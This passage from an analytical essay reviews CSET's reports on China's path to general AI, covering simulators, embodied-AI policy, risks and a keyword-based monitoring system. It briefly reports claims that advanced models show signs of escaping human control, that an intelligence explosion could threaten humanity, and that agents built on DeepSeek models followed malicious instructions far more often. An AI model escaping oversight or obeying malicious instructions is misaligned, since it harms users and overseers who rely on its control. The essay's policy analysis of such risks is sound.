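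The authors also saw a February 2025 paper by 16 Tsinghua researchers as continued work on the simulator. That paper appears to describe AgentSociety, a separate system that uses language models to control its simulated people. AgentSociety has generated 5 million interactions and can run more than 10,000 agents, according to 虎嗅网's *AI智能体从虚拟派对走向逃生模拟* (2026). That is far fewer agents than the millions claimed for Wuhan. The same article reports objections to this kind of simulation. Simulated people tend toward average reactions, but a few extreme reactions may decide what happens in a real disaster. The simulated crowd may also behave unrealistically even if each person in it behaves realistically.

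Simulating a society is also different from creating AGI. Hannas and colleagues wrote that the AI would become more general by learning from the people whose behavior it helped to manage. In the quoted statements, the builders mostly describe a tool for planning and government, and do not explain how better forecasts of traffic or public opinion would enable the AI to handle unfamiliar tasks of every kind.

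### Embodied AI becomes policy

By the end of 2025, embodied AI had moved from a few institutes into national planning. Hannas and colleagues traced the change in their December report, starting with Beijing's measures of May 2023. The main steps after that were as follows:

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Industry ministry | Gave priority to a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models |
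| April 2024 | Haidian District, Beijing | Published a three-year plan for research on embodied AI |
| October 2024 | National Library of Standards | Issued a grading scale for embodied AI whose last stage is AGI |
| February 2025 | Beijing city government | Planned about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027 |
| March 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time |
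| August 2025 | Shanghai city government | Published an industry plan running to 2028 |
| October 2025 | Communist Party Central Committee | Named embodied intelligence among technologies for faster development |

The timeline is strong evidence of official support for robots but weaker evidence of a separate path to AGI, because most of the targets concern products and industries. The industry ministry also wanted to build the robot's brain from a large model, and Pu Muming explicitly said that a language model could serve as that brain. Chinese embodied AI is therefore largely an extension of language models.

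The report's paper counts suggest wide academic interest in embodied AI. The team searched CSET's database and a Chinese one for papers on the subject from January 2022 to September 2025. Tsinghua led with 43, followed by Peking University with 26 and Zhejiang University with 17. Nine of the top 12 institutions were in Beijing or Shanghai. BIGAI is not among the 12, perhaps because its scientists also publish under their university affiliations. Publications rose steadily from the second quarter of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. The team linked a brief earlier rise, in the first quarter of 2023, to new robot centers in Beijing and Shanghai, but according to the report's own timeline, the Beijing center did not open until November 2023.

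The authors conceded that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI". They could not say how much of the research would speed up AGI and how much would only produce more useful robots, or how well Chinese teams were transferring skills from simulations to real environments.

### Have language models answered the critics?

In January 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that language models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning. They thought that methods such as chain-of-thought, in which a model works through a problem in written steps, improved the results without fixing this. Less than two years later, systems built on language models have solved famous open problems in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim that such systems cannot reason mathematically is no longer tenable, whether or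 not they contain anything like a separate "reasoning engine". Many of them go beyond predicting text by running programs, testing their own answers and working in teams, so their success supports building on language models rather than replacing them.

Chinese companies have also kept to this route. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an August article in the state-run Global Times, described Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as the largest that anyone could freely download. In July, Tang Jie, whom CSET had quoted among the doubters, announced a "Touch High" plan for AGI research at Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). According to 晓静, leading Chinese AI companies generally regard large models as the most efficient technology available now, but not as the final form of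 AGI.

Zhu still held this view in July 2026, when he told 晓静 that language models had improved at conversation and tool use but still differed in essence from general intelligence. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a general AI must set its own goals from its own values, a system that waits for instructions does not qualify, even if it can prove many theorems. But proving theorems matters a great deal if AGI means matching people at most cognitive tasks, as CSET wrote in May 2025. Zhu also suggested that the recent turmoil in technology shares might make people more willing to listen to him. Falling share prices may show that investors expected profits too soon, but they are weak evidence about which methods can produce AGI.

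His objection about the physical world has held up better. Proofs and programs suit language models unusually well because a computer can check the answers quickly and easily. A robot in a kitchen gets slower and messier feedback, and its mistakes break things. BIGAI's household scores measure the gap only for models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do much better.

Even a lasting gap would not prove that embodiment is the way to AGI. A system might match people at most intellectual work while remaining clumsy with blocks, and might then help engineers design better robots. Alibaba's chief executive expects intellectual and physical progress to reinforce each other. In a passage that Hannas and colleagues quoted in December 2025, he predicted that models would gather new data from constant interaction with the real world and improve themselves until they surpassed humans.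 On this view, physical experience is another source of training data for large models, so developers don't have to choose between the two.

Hannas and colleagues compared China's support for routes to AGI other than language models to its early investment in solar panels, which led China to make at least 75 percent of the world's supply. But solar panels already worked when China began to invest, and they mainly needed to become better and cheaper. Nobody has yet shown that an agent like Tong Tong can become generally intelligent. China's spending on robots is less risky, because a robot that can do useful work in a factory will pay for itself even if it never leads to AGI.

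## What dangers do the authors see, and how would they monitor them?

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues wrote that about half a dozen other states were just as likely as China to use advanced AI against the United States, and that several countries, including the United States, could build systems with catastrophic risks. They focused on China because its government wants to lead the world in AI, uses the technology to control its own citizens and, in their view, handles disasters badly. They also had practical reasons, since topics related to China "draw the most attention and hence are more likely to be funded", and a monitoring system that worked for China could later cover other countries.

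### The security case

The authors worry most about the "first-mover advantage" in the 2017 plan, which they take to mean a lead that grows as AI helps build better AI. Writers on AI safety call the extreme version an "intelligence explosion". Hannas and colleagues argued that even a small chance of this would justify watching for it.

The first step of the argument has become more plausible since 2022. In *Red Lines*, a June report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) notes that the Chinese company MiniMax credited its M2.7 model with an estimated 30 to 50 percent of the work on its own development. But a lasting lead also requires that followers cannot catch up. Remler estimates that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only roughly 3 to 12 months over the past two years, partly because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models.

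Hannas and colleagues had also warned of China's "second mover advantage", its skill at spotting foreign inventions and putting them to use. If followers can copy that well, an early lead may not last. The fear of a lasting lead is consistent with this warning only if AI at some point improves itself faster than rivals can imitate it, and nobody knows whether it will.

China gets much of its foreign technology legally. In October 2023, Hannas told Congress that legal support from American multinationals was "on a scale that shocks even this jaundiced observer" (*Testimony Before House Judiciary Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet*). The House of Representatives published the hearing, which covered theft, cybersecurity and AI, as *IP and Strategic Competition with China* (2023). In May 2025, Hannas and colleagues added that Zhu Songchun and Wu Zhiqiang, who lead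 the institute behind Wuhan's social simulator, had received many grants from US defense-oriented agencies during their careers in America. An alert about such ties would not show wrongdoing, so officials would still have to decide which kinds of cooperation to restrict.

The authors expect AI to strengthen repression whether or not it reaches human level. In 2022 they pointed to China's existing use of AI for political control and its ability to export the tools. They also cited neuroscientists who feared technology that could control minds "literally at the neuron level". In 2023 CSET listed influence operations among the tasks cognitive AI would help China carry out with less human supervision. In the Wuhan report, Hannas and colleagues found it hard to imagine that AI trained on Communist Party values and used to manage a city would leave room for Western freedoms. Zhu plays down any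 connection between the simulator and China's surveillance-heavy "safe cities".

The evidence for these dangers varies. AI surveillance is already in use, whereas neural mind control is speculation, and nobody has shown that the Wuhan simulator can predict what real people will do. Surveillance and censorship work with today's AI, so a list of institutes pursuing AGI is a poor guide to where repression will get worse.

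### Would China neglect safety?

Hannas and colleagues based their 2022 argument about AI accidents on COVID-19. They wrote that the pandemic began in China despite safeguards and that China was slow to answer other countries' requests for information. They saw no reason to expect more openness about an AI disaster and little chance that China would admit foreign safety inspectors. They also thought Chinese scientists might move faster by ignoring safety concerns that hold back other nations. As signs of a relaxed attitude, they quoted Huang Tiejun, who called superintelligence an "evolutionary trend", and Song Bing of the Berggruen Institute, who asked what was wrong with coexisting with it.

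Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal and a more authoritative source, has since taken a different view. Its November 2026 essay *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human control, and that an intelligence explosion might threaten humanity's survival. The essay is hard to reconcile with the idea that China's establishment sees nothing to fear in superintelligence, but it does not commit any laboratory to slowing down or the government to reporting an accident.

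Remler is skeptical of Chinese safety policy in general, which he considers an instrument of political control. He notes that a 2025 government framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among the safety risks. Developers of public AI products must register them and pass a security assessment before release. But a government that can block a model for political reasons can also block one for dangerous behavior, if it chooses to. The charge that China does not take the risks seriously is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, though whether it would hide an accident is still untested.

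### The "missile gap"

Hannas and colleagues also hoped that good monitoring would calm people down. They cited the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles. They feared that "fair-minded patriots" would make the same mistake about AI. These patriots might take Chinese announcements at face value, listen to badly informed pundits and back a crash program that set off a needless arms race. Better data could prevent this and reveal chances to work with China on AI safety, climate change or protecting species.

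The missile gap is an awkward example for a project based on public sources, because belief in it ended in 1961 mainly as a result of secret satellite photographs. In 2023 CSET drew another lesson from it, that a country unable to read its rival's scientific journals will probably try to get the information by spying, and the rival will then hide even more. CSET therefore urged both governments to keep their research visible to each other.

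The authors' later reports could also encourage the race they had warned about. In May 2025 they wrote that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek confirmed that the two countries were racing to build AGI. By December Hannas and colleagues were criticizing people who thought winning such a race meant spending ever more on large models. They objected to how America was running the race, and an official who wanted to speed up could find many reasons to do so in either report.

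### How the watchboard works

Analysts who look for secret nuclear programs have lists of warning signs, because people know how to build a bomb. Nobody has a recipe for general AI, so in 2022 Hannas and colleagues had to infer the signs from the literature on AGI and AI safety. They decided not to measure progress for the time being. The system would only show who in China was taking what steps. It was to work as follows:

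1. The team builds a database of people and organizations. It starts with the seed list of institutions and adds speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, staff of brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found in Chinese journals.
2. It draws up two lists of warning signs. One has 31 general signs, such as larger budgets, new buildings and the "disappearance" of important researchers. The other has 20 research topics, such as brain implants and artificial environments for learning.
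3. It turns these signs into more than 100 keywords, most of them in both English and Chinese.
4. Software regularly searches for the keywords in the database, in a large collection of scientific papers, and on the internet, including news feeds.
5. The software removes duplicates, counts how often the news mentions each topic and alerts the staff to possible matches.
6. People who read Chinese decide which results matter and whether to add them to the database.

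The authors wanted to survey AI experts regularly to determine which keywords should carry the most weight. They dismissed the idea that data science could do the job without linguists as "a fantasy". They said Chinese writing acts as a "soft encryption" that hides most of the useful material from foreign analysts.

The warning signs are harder to interpret than to find. The list includes AGI seminars, but also the disappearance of a line of research, which might mean that it has become secret. It also includes research on AI safety, so the Qiushi essay could count as a sign of progress toward general AI. Each sign makes some sense alone, but together they allow an analyst to read almost any change as progress. The authors planned to set thresholds for alerts but gave no values, and they did not report how many alerts were false.

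### Xiamen and Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues described two early cases, one they called a success and one they called a failure. The success concerned Xiamen University, where the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis had run a 20-person "China-Brain Project" until 2011. Seth Baum, who surveyed AGI projects around the world in 2017, had dropped Xiamen from his list. In 2021 the CSET team searched its database and the internet for signs of a revival.

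CSET found a new AI institute with an unusually large number of permanent or tenure-track posts. One professor there said the key to AGI was solving "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Ben Goertzel was a visiting professor. Xiamen researchers had also written 93 papers with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with CASIA and 11 with Alibaba. The authors regarded all five as current or future developers of AGI.

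The authors conceded that they had not found a "hot" AGI program at Xiamen University, but thought the university was moving back toward the subject. The joint papers are weak evidence for this, since they show only that people there work with big AI developers. The team also knew where to look because of de Garis's old project, so the case shows that it could follow up a lead, which is easier than discovering something new.

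The authors had no such lead in Wuhan. In mid-2021 they ranked Chinese organizations by the number of AI papers they had published in Chinese journals in 2020. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second with 1,249 papers, 67 fewer than the top organization, and two other Wuhan universities came 17th and 20th. These rankings surprised the authors, who had followed Chinese AI for years.

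Looking back, the CSET team saw other clues. They had treated Luo Qingming's $10.2 million brain-mapping grant and another of $2.8 million as outliers, although both went to scientists at the same Wuhan university. A professor in the city had sponsored AGI conferences since 2016. The team had even missed the May 2021 announcement of Wuhan's "general artificial intelligence platform".

The paper counts are the least convincing of these clues. The same school had already ranked first in 2015, and a school of information management may study AI for reasons unrelated to AGI. The missed announcement is much better evidence that the authors needed a watchboard. The platform's name includes 通用人工智能 (general AI), which is on their keyword list, so an ordinary news alert could have caught the announcement that experienced analysts overlooked.

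### What the keywords would miss

An alert works only if the keyword is the one that Chinese writers use. Several entries on the 2022 list fail this test:

| English entry | Chinese on the list | What the Chinese means | Usual term in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | 体现 | To reflect or show | 具身 |
| Intelligence explosion | 知识爆炸 | Knowledge explosion | 智能爆炸 |
| Architecture search | 建筑搜索 | Search for buildings | 架构搜索 |
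| Relative strength index (RSI) | 相对强度指数 | A stock-trading indicator | None; RSI in AI means recursive self-improvement |

The first error matters most because embodied AI later became so important. A Chinese professional association's 2025 white paper, quoted by Hannas and colleagues that December, divides the field into 15 areas, all of whose names use 具身 rather than 体现. Only two would match any Chinese keyword on the 2022 list, through the terms for "autonomous learning" and "consciousness". A search for 体现 would also return a lot of irrelevant text, because it is an everyday verb.

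A search of titles would still have found some important documents, such as Beijing's measures of May 2023, which have "general AI" in their title. It would have missed Shanghai's 2025 plan for the embodied AI industry, whose title doesn't include the term. The list also has no entry for large language models or robots.

Hannas and colleagues called the lists "a first attempt", invited experts to improve them and were testing software that could suggest new terms. They had also listed embodiment as a research topic, so they knew it mattered but chose the wrong Chinese word for it. By December 2025 they were searching for 具身智能 and 具身人工智能, the correct terms for embodied AI. A mistranslation is easy to fix once someone notices it. Searching for an idea that has no settled name yet is harder, and early warning would be most useful for such ideas.

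### What public sources can and cannot show

Even a perfect keyword search finds only what people publish, and people publish plans more readily than failures. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding said that foreigners consistently overestimate China's AI capabilities, partly because of the 2017 plan. Chinese models have become much stronger since then, but a plan is still not evidence of progress. A watchboard that counts news stories is especially prone to this mistake, because a city that advertises its AI industry will set off more alerts than a laboratory that works quietly.

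Access to scientific papers is another weakness. CSET reads Chinese journals through its university library's subscription to CNKI, a commercial database, and could lose that access. CSET's own collection of papers included CNKI and Web of Science in 2022, but by December 2025 it consisted of OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and three other sources, with CNKI searched separately. An analyst who compared counts from the two periods might mistake a change in coverage for a change in research.

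The most serious gap in the monitoring is that it does not measure what Chinese systems can do. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged in December 2025 that a few analysts reading public documents get only a "fractional view". They called for a larger effort to test China's claims and compare Chinese work with research elsewhere.

Remler examined models from seven Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and drew on tests by the US government. In one test, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. Remler is less interested in who will reach AGI first than in whether a Chinese model can already help with a cyberattack, strengthen censorship or make other countries dependent on Chinese software. He considers such a model dangerous even if an American one is better.

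Tests are stronger evidence of ability than papers or press releases, but they require a system to test. They would not have revealed BIGAI when it was still recruiting staff, or a military project that releases nothing. Public documents can show where people and money are going years before there is a product. CSET's reports are therefore much more useful for identifying projects than for judging how well they work.

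### What the authors proposed and what governments did

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues thought 11 people could run the watchboard. Six would be linguists, and the other five would manage the database, write software, edit reports, oversee the project and keep in touch with outside experts. No post was specifically for an AI researcher, although judging whether a Chinese result was important would be one of the hardest parts of the work. They estimated that China's own network for collecting foreign science and technology information had 100,000 people.

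In 2023 CSET made a more ambitious proposal, calling for a national program in which federal agencies, universities and policy institutes would track breakthrough technologies through public sources. It also wanted more contact with Chinese scientists, many of whom have worked in the United States, to discuss shared concerns such as safety. Those relationships are also channels for the technology transfer that Hannas warns about, and CSET did not explain how to encourage contact without encouraging the transfer.

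CSET warned American policymakers against limiting AGI development unilaterally or relying on unverifiable agreements, but it recognized that an unrestrained race was also risky. A watchboard would do little to make agreements verifiable. It might show that a well-known researcher had stopped publishing, but it could not confirm a halt in model training at a secret laboratory.

In 2025 the authors added that allies should monitor China together and that the United States should support routes to AGI beyond larger language models. "Competing approaches are needed," Hannas told Newsweek in a profile of the Wuhan report quoted by CSET. A modest investment in several approaches is sensible when nobody knows which will work, though China's spending on them does not show that any will.

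The US government has adopted some related ideas. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for evaluations of leading Chinese models. According to Remler, the Commerce Department had published only three by June 2026, each weeks or months after finishing the analysis. Remler also described cooperation with allies as still "limited and ad hoc". A bill introduced in the House in November 2025 would require annual reports on China's advanced AI. These steps fall well short of the national open-source program CSET proposed, and the authors were still asking for a broad monitoring effort in December 2025.

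Remler's proposals focus on speed and testing. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and Congress to provide $10 million to $20 million a year for the work. National laboratories would run secret tests of military, cyber and biological uses, and officials from nine close partners would meet American officials every month. He also wants a public report on China's AI industry and supply chains twice a year. This proposal is the closest to CSET's, and the government would need people who can read Chinese sources to write the report.
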